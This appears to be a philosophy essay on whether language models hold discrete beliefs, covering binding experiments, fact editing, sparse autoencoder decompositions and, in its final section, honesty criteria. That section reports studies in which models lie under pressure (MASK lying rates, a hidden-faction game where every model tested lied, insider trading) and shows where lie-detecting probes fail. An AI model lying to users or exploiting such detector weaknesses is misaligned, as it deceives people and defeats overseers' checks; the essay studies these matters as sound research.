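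Tacit beliefs cause a different excess, because they are unlimited in number, so no log could list all of a system's attitudes. Chalmers suggests logging only active or significant ones. Tsvetkov replies that a log of active attitudes would omit, for example, a stereotype stored in the weights that biases many of the model's answers. Tsvetkov adds that choosing attitudes by their causal effects might miss some that matter only in combination. This second reply supports the sceptic about propositional modularity more than Tsvetkov intends, because modularity requires beliefs to be separate causes, and a belief with no detectable effect of its own would not be one.

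Even a correct list of bound propositions need not be a list of beliefs. In one test, Feng and colleagues began each text with "Always answer the opposite." The model's answers then gave all six facts correctly for only 7% of the template texts, but the probe still recovered all six for 98%. Feng and colleagues conclude that the model represented the text faithfully and answered unfaithfully. That is plausible, but the probe recovers the text's content. The model would presumably also bind Alice to Laos on reading "Suppose that Alice lives in Laos," which would not require it to believe that she lives there.

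Tsvetkov mentions work on a "truth direction" that appears to determine whether a model treats a statement as true. This could help separate beliefs from suppositions, but a model that accepts one proposition in a text and rejects another has to keep track of which attitude goes with which proposition. The binding problem therefore arises again for attitudes. Chalmers considers whether latents for attitudes combine with propositions by some such mechanism, but so far this is only a suggestion.

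### Changing and using one fact from a text

Beliefs are functionally discrete only if a system can gain, lose and use them one at a time. Feng and colleagues came close to testing this for facts that a model has just read. They wrote texts about three people in three countries, exchanged the contents of the binding subspace between two of the names at every layer, and asked the model where each person lived. The exchange should have swapped the model's answers for those two people and left its answer for the third unchanged. They reported the lowest accuracy among the three questions, so a high score required the model to still place the third person correctly. Exchanging 50 dimensions was enough for the swaps to succeed, but exchanging random subspaces of any size was not.

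This is quite good evidence that facts held in activations can change separately, but it is limited to short texts with a simple structure, and the swap changes two facts at once. With three people, the swaps worked, but the measure of how well binding vectors match didn't clearly distinguish the second person from the third. Dai and colleagues moved one city at a time, which is closer to changing a single fact, but their map of the grid records the score of the city they moved, so it is weaker evidence about whether the other facts stayed the same.

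Clouseau's case is harder because either of his two beliefs would support his conclusion. Suppose a model reads that the hotel is closed and that the train isn't running, and concludes that the butler is lying. Removing the fact about the train has the same weakness as Clark's counterfactual test, because the model could still reach that conclusion from the fact about the hotel.

We can avoid this by removing one fact while holding the other's contribution to later layers at its value from the original run. A fact that contributed nothing in the original run then can't replace the one we removed.

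| What the model used | Remove train only | Remove train, hold hotel fixed | Remove hotel, hold train fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train, with hotel in reserve | Conclusion stays | Conclusion fails | Conclusion stays |
| Hotel, with train in reserve | Conclusion stays | Conclusion stays | Conclusion fails |
| Both, each sufficient | Conclusion stays | Conclusion stays | Conclusion stays |

The binding experiments are simpler, because only one of the stated facts answers each question. They show that a model can draw on one fact and not another when only one is relevant. If the experiment in the table gave either of the first two patterns, it would show that a model can also do this when both facts are relevant. Ramsey and colleagues thought that distinguishing between the relevant fact a model used and the one it didn't made no sense in a distributed system.

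### Editing a stored fact

Facts that a model learned in training are in its weights, so Henry's belief about his keys needs a different test. Chalmers describes a 2022 experiment in which Meng and colleagues tried to find where the language model GPT-J stores the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. They corrupted the activations for "The Eiffel Tower" so that the model no longer completed the sentence with "Paris". Then they restored the original activations one place at a time to see which brought the answer back. Certain activations in a middle layer mattered most, apart from those at the last position just before the output, where an effect was expected. The researchers then adjusted that layer so that the model produced "Rome" instead.

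A successful edit has to meet two competing requirements. It should leave unrelated facts alone, or else the belief wasn't discrete. It should also change whatever depends on the edited fact, or else the model has only learned to complete one sentence differently. Someone who really came to believe that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome would also expect to find it in Italy and look for it on a map of Rome.

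The edit did have some of the right consequences. The edited model advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But Chalmers reports that later work found such edits fragile. For example, the prompt "Rome has a tower called" did not lead the model to name the Eiffel Tower. Edits also seem to follow words more than concepts, since the model treats "cheese" and "fromage" quite separately. So a belief introduced by an edit may disappear when someone reverses the question or asks it in French.

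One explanation is that the model stores what we would call a single belief in several places. One connection might supply "Paris" when the text mentions the Eiffel Tower, and another might supply "Eiffel Tower" when the text mentions Paris. Changing the first would not change the second. If so, the network has separable states, but they are smaller than beliefs. "Believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris" would then describe a group of states that usually occur together but that an experimenter can change separately.

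Even a perfectly local edit wouldn't show that the original fact had its own vehicle. Suppose that a layer multiplies an activation $k_i$ for each subject by a weight matrix $W$ to get the answer. To change the answer for $k_1$ by a vector $c$ and leave the others alone, we need to add a matrix $\Delta$ with $\Delta k_1 = c$ and $\Delta k_j = 0$ for every other subject. If $k_1$ is perpendicular to the other activations, we can use

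$$\Delta = \frac{c\,k_1^\top}{\lVert k_1 \rVert^2}$$

This may change every weight in the layer, but it affects only one answer. More generally, a suitable $\Delta$ exists whenever $k_1$ is not a weighted sum of the other activations. A layer that stores more facts than it has dimensions can't meet this condition for all of them, so some edits will have side effects. But the condition depends only on the activations, not on how $W$ produced the original answer.

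A calculator program shows why this matters. A programmer could add a line that makes it return 43 for 17 + 25 and leaves every other sum unchanged. The wrong answer would have a vehicle of its own, but the right answer never had one, because the program computed it by the same rule as all the others. Deleting the answer would be no better as a test, since the programmer could as easily make the program return an error for that one sum. Further questions would probably reveal the exception, because the program would still return 42 for 25 + 17. The similar failure of "Rome has a tower called" suggests that the edit may have added an exception for certain prompts without replacing whatever the model had stored about the tower.

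## Whether belief vehicles are discovered or produced by the decomposition

A programmer who adds an exception for 17 + 25 to a calculator gives it a vehicle it didn't have before. Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't change the network under study, but the boundaries between the SAE's latents might still come from the method rather than the network. Neuroscientists have the same worry about the patterns they find in brains. In *The Vehicle Indeterminacy Problem*, Mace turns this worry into an argument against philosophers who hold that vehicles are real even if contents are partly a matter of convenience. Mace counts Shea and Egan among them.

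### Finding the same vehicle again

Scientists usually accept that something is real once they can find it by different means. According to Mace, a realist about vehicles therefore has to show that researchers find the same vehicle at different times, in different brains and with different tools, which requires a standard for what counts as the same. For example, researchers can alter an animal's genes so that its active neurons glow green. If a partly different group glows the next day, it may or may not count as the same vehicle, depending on whether the standard is which neurons are active, how they connect or where they send their signals. The standard can't require an exact match, because connections in a brain change from moment to moment.

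Mace considers some ways around this. One could build a tool that detects only real vehicles, but checking the tool would require already knowing which patterns are real vehicles. One could also manipulate a pattern and see whether anything happens, but interventions on brains are imprecise, so it's often unclear what caused the effect. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from zebra finches. Briefly silencing one brain region disrupts the bird's song at once, but after permanent damage to that region the song recovers. The brief silencing had also disturbed circuits downstream.

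In practice, neuroscientists cope by coarse-graining, or ignoring differences between patterns. For example, they smooth a neuron's sequence of spikes, or treat all active clusters in a given area as the same. Mace adapts Shea's requirements for typing vehicles to describe when this works. But a coarse-grained pattern that researchers can find repeatedly may combine several vehicles or omit details that the brain uses. Mace concludes that coarse-graining is good scientific practice but doesn't establish that the vehicles are real.

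In *On Vehicle Indeterminacy in Memory Neuroscience*, Mace separates two problems. A candidate vehicle may have no clear boundary, as when nobody can say which neurons belong to a group, or there may be rival candidates, as when a memory might be stored in molecules, synapses or groups of neurons. Coarse-graining helps with unclear boundaries but not with rivals, since defining a group by the percentage of neurons active in a region simply leaves the synapses and molecules out of the description.

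The usual test for whether SAE latents match is also a coarse-graining, because it treats directions up to about 46 degrees apart as the same. Retraining an SAE with a new seed repeats the same method. All SAEs assume that activations are sparse sums of directions, so agreement between them can't rule out that this assumption produced the parts. The subspaces that unstable latents share have the same weakness, because researchers found them with SAEs too. The evidence for the days-of-the-week curve is stronger, because Wurgaft and colleagues traced it both from averaged activations and from the model's answers, and neither method uses a dictionary.

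Finding the same latent across dictionaries also doesn't show what it represents, as *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) points out. A realist about vehicles alone can accept this, but a belief needs content as well.

Some of Mace's difficulties are specific to brains. In an artificial network, researchers can record every activation exactly, repeat a run, and change one number while holding the others fixed. Some problems with interventions remain, because later parts of a language model can compensate when researchers remove an attention head, much as the finch's brain does. Mace describes the indeterminacy in neuroscience as a gap in our knowledge, but if two decompositions of an artificial network still fit equally well after every possible experiment, there is no hidden fact about the network that could decide between them.

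### Atomic realism

Atomic realists think that a network has its own features and that better dictionaries will converge on them. The uniqueness theorem of Peng and colleagues supports this view, as does the persistence of many common latents. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defends it by extending Hilary Putnam's claim that the success of science would be a miracle if scientific theories weren't at least roughly true. Neural networks also make successful predictions about new data, so by the same reasoning their internal states probably correspond to structure in the world. Suppose a researcher's explanation of a network correctly predicts the activations at every layer, and interventions confirm what those activations represent. This success would also be a miracle unless the explanation roughly matched the network's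 own computation, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call its ur-explanation. They conclude that the ur-explanation is unique and that we should be realists about features.

I don't think the argument can establish uniqueness, even if it supports realism about something.

They define an explanation as faithful to the extent that its intermediate activations match the network's. The six-entry and nine-entry dictionaries both reproduce the vector for a blue square exactly, so they are equally faithful. When two explanations succeed equally, their success is evidence only for what they share.

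Critics of atomic realism often have a more ambitious version in mind, the strong feature hypothesis. It holds that a network's whole computation consists of features, each with its own direction and a simple meaning. But it's unclear which meanings are simple. "Dog" seems simple, but it can be divided into breeds. Larger dictionaries don't necessarily help, since a dictionary with one entry for every training example would reconstruct them all without explaining anything. And some variables may have no meaning outside the computation. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, but the counter needn't stand for anything in the input or the output.

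An atomic realist can accept these points by allowing atoms without simple meanings, because the uniqueness theorem doesn't involve meaning. What Dennett calls tacit representation is harder to accommodate. A chess program probably represents the board, but it needn't represent the rule for moving knights. It might instead have a collection of routines that together never move a knight illegally. Similarly, a program that searches thousands of continuations before it moves has a state that represents its choice, but perhaps none that represents its reasons. If much of a language model's knowledge is tacit in this way, a complete list of its features would omit many of its beliefs.

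Grindrod also discusses a problem that Jerry Fodor raised for theories that divide meanings into parts. If being coloured is part of the meaning of "red", there should be a remainder that distinguishes red from the other colours. But nothing could have this remainder without being coloured, so it doesn't seem to be a possible meaning by itself. In activation space, we can always get a remainder vector by subtracting one direction from another, such as pet from dog, but this doesn't show that the remainder has a content.

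### Stable regions

Coarse realists look for vehicles among larger units, such as subspaces or regions, that stay the same when individual latents don't. Hu and colleagues recommend a similar approach: treat the choice of unit as a hypothesis, test what stays the same across seeds and conditions, and revise the unit if necessary. Besides the reproducible subspaces, they cite studies in which a circuit's algorithm stayed fairly constant across training and model size while the components that carried it out changed.

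Experiments can sometimes show whether to count one large unit or several smaller ones. Hu and colleagues describe a study in which neurons in both halves of a mouse's motor area signalled which movement the animal was about to make. This could have been one state spread over both halves, or a separate state in each. When the experimenters briefly silenced one half, its activity soon returned to its previous course. When they silenced both, the activity didn't recover before the waiting period ended. So each half could maintain the activity alone and restore it in the other. In a language model, researchers could similarly disturb part of a subspace and check whether later layers repaired it.

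Mace's point about rivals still applies, however. A stable subspace may still contain smaller vehicles, and those may be what matters for beliefs. Suppose one stable subspace encodes the facts about both the train and the hotel. If the vehicle is the whole subspace, it is in use whichever fact Clouseau relies on. To distinguish the two cases, a coarse realist has to appeal to regions or directions within the subspace and then say where those begin and end.

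### Several kinds of vehicle

Perhaps it's a mistake to look for one kind of unit. Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, argues that a network can have several kinds of vehicle, as a language has both words that refer to objects and sentences that are true or false. In a transformer, a direction can carry content, but so can a relation between the vectors at two positions. An attention head computes such a relation when it decides how much position $i$ should take from position $j$:

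$$\mathrm{score}_{ij} = (W_Q h_i) \cdot (W_K h_j)$$

Mallory also distinguishes vehicles whose relations mirror relations in the world from vehicles that are mere labels, like the arbitrary numbers some systems assign to words.

This view is less permissive than it sounds, because Mallory holds that a relation between vehicles represents something only if some operation uses it. Older recurrent networks compress a text into a single vector and have no operation that compares the vectors of different words. The distance between two words' vectors therefore represents nothing in those networks, though a researcher could measure it. In a transformer, attention heads make such relations available to the rest of the computation.

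Pluralism fits the evidence well, since researchers have found directions, rings and binding vectors. But it is compatible with there being exactly one correct list of vehicles, as long as that list includes more than one kind. It also leaves open whether the vector for a blue square contains one direction or two. Someone who says both answers are correct goes beyond Mallory's claim and needs to explain how both can be.

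### Choosing by the task

Pragmatists hold that the right decomposition depends on what one wants to explain. Mace ends up sympathetic to this view of neural vehicles. Ayonrinde and Jaburi are realists about features, but they also supply some of the best reasons for pragmatism. They point out that how precise an explanation must be, and how its precision is measured, both depend on the researcher's purpose. Someone who wants to steer a model roughly can ignore details that matter to someone who wants to guarantee its safety. Methods also involve assumptions. A researcher who keeps only the $k$ largest latent values, for example, assumes that a feature is rarely both weakly active and important.

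Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, show how many explanations can fit one network. They trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs was 1. They then searched it for explanations in terms of logic gates and found 85 subnetworks that did the task perfectly when everything else was removed. Each subnetwork had on average 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons. They also looked for places where the network might implement either of two candidate algorithms. They found 159 that scored perfectly on tests that swapped internal states, including some for each algorithm.

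The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted subnetworks rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once, up to four, reduced the number. A language model has far more neurons but also far more tasks, so we can't tell from these results how many explanations to expect for one. Méloux and colleagues suggest that having many explanations may not matter if we only need an explanation to help us predict and control the network.

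Choosing a decomposition to suit one's aims is reasonable for many purposes, but it is hard to reconcile with representationalism about belief. If the choice settled whether a network had a vehicle with the content *p*, then two researchers with different aims could give opposite answers about whether it believes that *p*, and both be right. A pragmatist could reply that the aims determine only which true description is useful. We choose between a street map and an underground map according to the journey, and either can be wrong about where a station is. But where a station is doesn't depend on our aims, so on this reply, which vehicles a network has might not depend on them either.

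### No discrete belief states

Eliminativists about discrete belief states draw a simpler conclusion from the same evidence. Perhaps researchers haven't found separate vehicles for stored beliefs because there aren't any. This would explain why edits to a stored fact often fail when someone rephrases the question, and it fits Ramsey and colleagues' argument that every weight helps to store many facts. It would also explain why latents rarely represent propositions, although that could equally be a limitation of SAEs.

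The main difficulty for the eliminativist view is the evidence from binding that a network can hold some propositions in separable states, at least briefly. Eliminativists can limit their claim to beliefs stored in the weights, where the evidence for discrete states is weaker.

Even there, the alternative to discrete beliefs may have more structure than a mass of dispositions. Budding (2025) argues in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* that language models can acquire tacit knowledge in the philosopher Martin Davies's sense. Roughly, a system tacitly knows a rule if a single internal state explains all the steps that the rule covers. A calculator could tacitly know how to carry a digit because the same part of its program runs whenever it carries, even if it has no state for the fact that 17 + 25 is 42. If one state in a language model explained all its answers about where the Eiffel Tower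 is, however the question was worded, that state would be close to a discrete belief. Eliminativists and their opponents can therefore test whether a model's states meet Davies's condition.

### Belief without vehicles

Giving up discrete belief states doesn't require giving up beliefs, because interpretationists can ascribe beliefs to a system whatever its vehicles are like. But interpretations can be underdetermined too. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a conference abstract, applies this old objection to Chalmers's thought log. If several incompatible sets of beliefs and desires make equally good sense of a system, there is no unique log to recover.

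Suppose someone takes an umbrella whenever the expected cost of getting wet is more than 1. She might think the chance of rain is 50% and put the cost of getting wet at 4, or think the chance is 10% and put the cost at 20. The expected cost is 2 either way, so she takes the umbrella. Her choices in other situations, such as whether she accepts a bet on the weather, might help us tell which is true. But W. V. O. Quine and Donald Davidson thought that there would always be rival interpretations that fit all the evidence, with no objective criterion to decide between them (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*).

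Davidson didn't find this alarming. He compared it to measuring temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, where the numbers differ but the facts are the same. *On the nature of meaning and its indeterminacy* (1995) examines how far the comparison holds, and distinguishes indeterminacy about what words refer to from indeterminacy about which sentences are true. The comparison seems to fit reference better. If we reinterpret a name and adjust the predicates to compensate, every sentence can keep its truth value, just as a temperature stays the same when we change scales. It is less clear how to convert between an interpretation that ascribes a belief that *p* and one that ascribes a belief that not-*p*.

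The abstract concludes that we must either reject interpretationism or find constraints strict enough to fix a unique interpretation. It also describes interpretations as depending on a system's internal organisation, so vehicles could supply some of those constraints. An interpretationist who uses them is more likely to reach a unique interpretation, but can no longer avoid the question of how to individuate vehicles.

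### From several decompositions to artefacts

Several decompositions can fit the same activations without their parts being artefacts of the method. A knife can cut an orange into many different sets of slices, but the orange also has segments that were there before the cut. To show that the parts of every decomposition are artefacts, one would have to show that nothing about the network, including how later layers use the activations, favours any decomposition over the others.

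Different decompositions also need not conflict. Many of the explanations that Méloux and colleagues counted as incompatible place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. If two subnetworks can each do the task alone, both claims about what they can do are true, but how much each contributes when both are running remains an open question.

Méloux and colleagues also find many interpretations of a single subnetwork because they allow each gate only two values, so an interpreter has to choose how to group the values of a neuron that has more. Suppose a neuron adds two inputs that are each 0 or 1, so that its value is 0, 1 or 2. The neuron computes OR if we count both 1 and 2 as "true", and AND if we count only 2. Both interpretations are coarse-grainings of the same state, and neither is false if we take it only as a claim about what one can read from the neuron.

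Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe motion in different terms but make the same predictions. Few people doubt that planets move because there are two formulations. At most, they conclude that we should be careful about assuming every term in either formulation names a separate thing. By the same reasoning, our beliefs about a network should depend more on what the fitting decompositions agree about than on how many there are.

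### What stays the same in other coordinates

The comparison with coordinate systems can be made exact. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, considers a layer whose activation $h$ the next layer reads with a weight matrix $W$. For any invertible matrix $D$,

$$Wh = (WD^{-1})(Dh)$$

so we can replace every activation $h$ with $Dh$, adjust the weights that read it, and leave the network's outputs as they were. But $D$ may stretch some directions more than others, which changes the angles between vectors. Cain tried this on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. Its predictions stayed the same, but the cosine similarity between two activations changed by 0.13 on average, and about one or two of each activation's ten nearest neighbours dropped off the list.

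This affects SAEs too. In the toy model with colours on one axis and shapes on the other, when their strengths were independent, the average sparsity penalty was slightly lower for diagonal directions (0.94) than for separate colour and shape directions (1). Stretching the colour axis by a factor of three and dividing the weights that read it by three leaves the model's computation unchanged. But the penalty now favours the colour and shape directions, with an average of 2 against $\tfrac{2}{3}\sqrt{10} \approx 2.11$ for the diagonals.

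Cain suggests that one could choose standard coordinates, for instance by rescaling the activations so that they vary equally in every direction. That would give a definite answer, but not necessarily the right one. In this case, it would undo the stretching and restore the preference for diagonals.

Transformers allow less freedom to transform the activation space than Cain's examples do. Before a module reads the residual stream, a normalisation step divides the vector by a measure of its size. Stretching the space would change those sizes, and adjusting the weights couldn't in general compensate. Rotations are still possible, but they don't change cosine similarities. The angles between directions are therefore less arbitrary in a residual stream than in a simple classifier, although this doesn't show that the network uses them.

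A claim that doesn't depend on the coordinates can still depend on the dictionary. The table separates these two kinds of dependence, assuming that we transform any dictionary along with the activations and do not retrain it.

| Claim about a layer | Same in all coordinates | Same for all dictionaries that fit |
|---|---|---|
| A linear classifier can tell whether the subject is plural | Yes | Yes |
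| The average activations for weekdays lie in one plane | Yes | Yes |
| An attention head gives two positions a certain score | Yes | Yes |
| Putting in the activation from another text changes the answer | Yes | Yes |
| Two words are among each other's nearest neighbours | No | Yes |
| The input activates a latent for blue | Yes | No |
| Removing the dog latent makes pets less likely as a topic | Yes | No |
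| Two latents have a cosine similarity above 0.7 | No | No |

The row on nearest neighbours raises a problem for Grindrod's holism. Grindrod and colleagues hold that two spaces capture a word's meaning in the same way to the extent that the word has the same nearest neighbours in both. By that standard, stretching the space could change what a word means in a network without changing anything the network does. Mallory's relations avoid this problem when an attention head computes them, because the adjusted weights cancel the change of coordinates in the attention score.

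Some claims about belief might be invariant in both ways. To test whether a model used the fact about the train, with the hotel's contribution held fixed, we could replace whole activation vectors with those from a text that lacks the fact. The result would depend on the replacement text and on where in the network we intervened, but not on any dictionary. So it could be a fact about the network that it used one premise and not the other, even if there were no fact about which latent was the vehicle. But this method works only while the two facts occupy different positions. Once a later position combines them in one activation vector, replacing the whole vector would remove both, and changing only one would again require a way to divide the vector.

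## Honesty criteria that refer to internal states

A lie is an assertion that the speaker believes to be false, whether or not it is false. The corresponding criterion for AI counts a model as honest if it asserts only what it believes. To apply this criterion, we need evidence of the model's beliefs other than the assertion itself, because otherwise no assertion could count as a lie. That evidence can come from the model's outputs on other occasions or from its internal states.

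A model's behavior on other occasions isn't always enough to tell whether it lied. Suppose a model tells one person that a sample is contaminated and later tells another that it is clean. It may have lied to the second person, or something in the second conversation may have changed its belief. Whether it lied depends on what it believed when it spoke to the second person. For a representationalist, that depends on whether it was then in a state that represented the sample as contaminated and had the role of a belief.

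*Truthful AI* (Evans et al., 2021) distinguished honesty, which is saying what one believes, from truthfulness, which is avoiding false statements. It recommended holding AI systems to a standard of truthfulness, partly because lies are harder to assess than false statements. In its 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge, the Alignment Research Center instead asked how to get at an AI's beliefs. In the report's main example, an AI guards a diamond, and a thief tampers with the camera so that the diamond still appears to be there. The AI's internal model of the room may include the theft. The problem is to train the AI to report what it knows rather than what a person watching the screen would conclude. This assumes that the AI has an internal state for its answer to match.

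### How MASK estimates belief

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a lie as a statement $S$ that differs from the model's belief $B$ and is intended to make someone believe $S$. It takes $B$ to be the answer the model gives when nothing pressures it to lie, provided that the model answers related questions consistently, and doesn't look for $B$ inside the model.

Each of the 1,500 examples concerns a checkable proposition, such as a country's poverty rate. One prompt gives the model a reason to misstate it, for instance by asking for a misleading press statement. The researchers also ask about the proposition neutrally three times, and for yes-or-no propositions they add two indirect questions. Another language model identifies the answer each response gives. If the neutral answers conflict, the researchers count the model as having no belief. The lying rates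 they list range from 27% of examples for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. When they later asked GPT-4o whether it had lied, its answers matched the researchers' verdicts 84% of the time.

The honesty score is one minus the share of lies, so a model with no belief about a proposition can't lose points on it. A model that answered every neutral question at random would have very few beliefs by this test, so it would score as almost perfectly honest. Ren and colleagues therefore also report how often each model is openly honest, and no model was openly honest in more than 46% of examples. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, this means at least 27% of examples ended in evasion, refusal or no belief.

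MASK also doesn't test for intent; the researchers build it into the scenarios. It doesn't test for belief either in one category of examples. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) explains that MASK includes no neutral questions when the prompt itself supplies the facts. The model counts as believing what it was told, even if it misread the prompt.

### The contaminated sample

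Suppose that a model working as a laboratory assistant reads a report of bacterial growth in a sample, then tells a client waiting for the results that the sample is clean. Let its activation vector just before it answers be $x = s + c$, where $s$ and $c$ are perpendicular unit vectors. One dictionary has a latent along $s + c$, labelled "the sample is contaminated". Another instead has separate latents along $s$ and $c$, labelled "sample" and "contaminated". Both dictionaries reconstruct $x$ exactly.

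Suppose our criterion is that a model lies if it denies that *p* while it tokens a belief that *p*, and we look for the belief among the latents. With the first dictionary, we find a latent with the right content, and if it also plays the role of a belief, the model has lied. With the second, we find two concepts but no proposition, so we have no verdict. It would be a mistake to count the model as honest in this case, as MASK's score in effect does when a belief is missing, because that result would depend on our choice of dictionary.

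The first dictionary's label is justified only if the vector $s + c$ occurs just when the text has established that the sample is contaminated. If the question "Was the sample contaminated?" also produced $s + c$, the latent would be active when nothing had established contamination, and its label would be wrong. When the label is justified, the second dictionary's latents for "sample" and "contaminated" are active together, with equal strength, on exactly the occasions when the text has established contamination. The second dictionary therefore loses no information about the proposition, but spreads it across two latents.

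We could count combinations of latents as beliefs. But most combinations of active latents don't express a proposition that the model accepts, so we would have to test what each combination indicates and what effects it has. We could run the same tests on the whole activation vector without a dictionary.

### What the verdict depends on

Criteria for honesty can refer to several kinds of evidence, and only some of them change with the decomposition.

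| Evidence of belief | Changes with the dictionary? | What else the verdict depends on |
|---|---|---|
| A latent with a certain label | Yes | How the label was chosen |
| A probe or subspace fitted to whole activations | No | The training examples and the layer |
| The effect of replacing a whole activation | No | The replacement text and the place of the change |
| Answers in other contexts | No | Which contexts count as free of pressure |

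A linear probe, or linear classifier, gives the vector $x$ the score $w \cdot x$ for some learned direction $w$. If a dictionary with directions $a_i$ reconstructs $x$ exactly with values $z_i$, then

$$w \cdot x = \sum_i z_i\,(w \cdot a_i)$$

so we can calculate the same score from the latents of any such dictionary. If $w = s + c$, the latent for the whole proposition has the value $\sqrt{2}$ and the weight $\sqrt{2}$, which gives 2. The two separate latents each have the value 1 and the weight 1, which also gives 2. The dictionaries disagree about whether a single latent represents contamination, but the probe's score is the same.

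Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, compared probes on raw activations with probes on 131,072 SAE latents at the same layer of Gemma-2-27B. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest answer, which is 0.5 for guessing. For ordinary linear probes on four kinds of lie, the AUROCs were 0.67, 0.51, 0.48 and 0.35 with raw activations and 0.67, 0.46, 0.48 and 0.31 with latents. The SAE made little difference, and both versions performed poorly. Probes trained and tested on the same kind of lie did much better, reaching 0.92 on one kind with either representation. A probe's classifications therefore depend heavily on the lies in its training data.

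### Latents labelled "deception"

One could also look for lying itself rather than the belief that the model contradicts. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) put models in a game where the leader of a secret faction does best by claiming to belong to the other side. All 38 models lied at least once. In Gemma, latents with automatic labels such as "deception and betrayal" were inactive in most of the lies, although one for secrecy was reliably active. In Llama 3.3 70B, the researchers turned more than 100 deception-related latents up or down, and the model still lied about its faction. Similar changes to latents for bananas did stop it from mentioning bananas.

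This is good evidence against relying on the labels, but weaker evidence that SAEs miss the relevant beliefs. A person who lies about her age needs a belief about her age, but she doesn't need to be thinking about deception. In the game, the relevant belief is the model's belief that it leads the secret faction. A latent labeled "deception" may track whether a text is about deception, which is to be expected when the label is written from the texts that activate the latent.

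DeLeeuw and colleagues had more success with a different task. They used the activations of many unlabelled latents to separate responses to 149 prompts about insider trading into those that made the trade and those that refused. A model can make an illegal trade without saying anything it believes to be false, so this doesn't show that the latents distinguish lies from honest statements. The latents whose activations differed most between the two groups concerned trading, market regulation and quantities in structured data. The researchers describe all these findings as preliminary.

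### What truth probes track

A model playing a flat-earther will say that the Earth is flat. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) count this as a lie in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, because they define a model's default belief as what it consistently says as a helpful assistant with no incentive to lie. They collected 8,916 answers from three models, half given as the assistant and half as characters such as conspiracy theorists and medieval physicians, and tested eight earlier probes on them.

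On the original data, a probe could succeed by detecting whether the prompt asked for a character, so the researchers also placed the true and false answers after the same character prompt. In a further test, they reversed the usual connection between truth and following instructions. For example, they asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets and compared "(13)" with "[11]". The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

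| What the probe learned from | Original prompts | Same character prompt | Correct answer breaks the format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts stated under honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Facts, plus cases where the instructions require a false answer | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

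The last row is von Klinski and colleagues' own probe. They designed its training data to break the link between truth and compliance, so its perfect score on the format test isn't surprising. Its score with the same character prompt is more impressive, because its training data contained no such characters. But passing tests of this kind doesn't guarantee that a probe will work in other settings. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on the format test and on two similar ones, yet scored 0.171 when the answers followed the same character prompt.

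Probes face another problem when a lie and an honest answer use the same words. In one dataset, models deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions, although other tests show that they know some of them, so "I do not know the answer" is sometimes a lie and sometimes true. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) found that, for Llama 3.3 70B, checking only whether a reply denied knowledge distinguished lies from honest replies in this dataset with an AUROC of 0.916. A standard probe scored 0.12.

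Moustafa and colleagues, who got similarly low scores on these lies with other models, infer that a false denial's internal representation is the reverse of an ordinary fabrication's. The importance of wording suggests a simpler explanation, that the probes score denials as honest whether or not they are. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) reports that probes transfer better if they use only a few directions derived from honest and deceptive role-play. But when Al Zami and colleagues rebuilt such a direction for Llama, it too ranked the honest answers above the lies, scoring 0.148.

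To control for wording, Al Zami and colleagues looked for a direction that separates knowing from not knowing. They used 60 general-knowledge questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. They inserted the same denial as the model's reply to every question, then subtracted the average activation for the unanswerable questions from the average for the answerable ones. On two models, the resulting direction distinguished lies from honest denials in exactly the same words. It did so narrowly on a third model and failed on a fourth. The lies and honest denials answer different questions, so the direction could still partly reflect differences between the questions.

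A detector may rank lies above honest answers well enough to be useful, yet not be reliable enough to support accusing a model of lying. When Al Zami and colleagues set thresholds that flagged only 1% of honest answers in each dataset, none of the six detectors they compared caught even half of the lies on any model.

Other work is more encouraging. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that probes can effectively detect sabotage and deception that a model doesn't put into words. *Rift* (2026) measures the rank of the model's activations, roughly how many independent directions they fill, without using a probe for truth. It finds a higher rank for every lie that the model invented than for the corresponding true answer. Higher rank could be a useful sign of lying, but it wouldn't identify which belief the model contradicted. Rank also tends to increase with the length of the text, so the comparison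 has to account for length.

### Failed measurements and undefined criteria

When a lie detector fails, the model may have had a belief that the detector missed, or the honesty criterion may not have determined whether the model had one. The first case is like a thermometer with a poor sensor, which gives a wrong reading of a definite temperature. The second is like asking for the temperature of a house whose rooms differ, where a better sensor won't help until we specify which room or what average is meant.

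The low scores on the format test are failed measurements. The model's unpressured answers establish its default belief about 7 + 6, but the probes rank the wrong sum above the right one. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that truth probes trained only where models complied with a request for the truth scored near zero when models answered deceptively. Probes trained on both situations scored 1.000 at the same final layer. The information was still there, so a score far below chance doesn't show that a model no longer represents the truth.

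This case differs from the contaminated sample because we have assumed that both dictionaries reconstruct the activation perfectly, so neither noise nor a badly trained SAE explains the missing verdict. If the criterion requires a latent for the proposition but doesn't specify a dictionary, nothing determines which verdict is correct.

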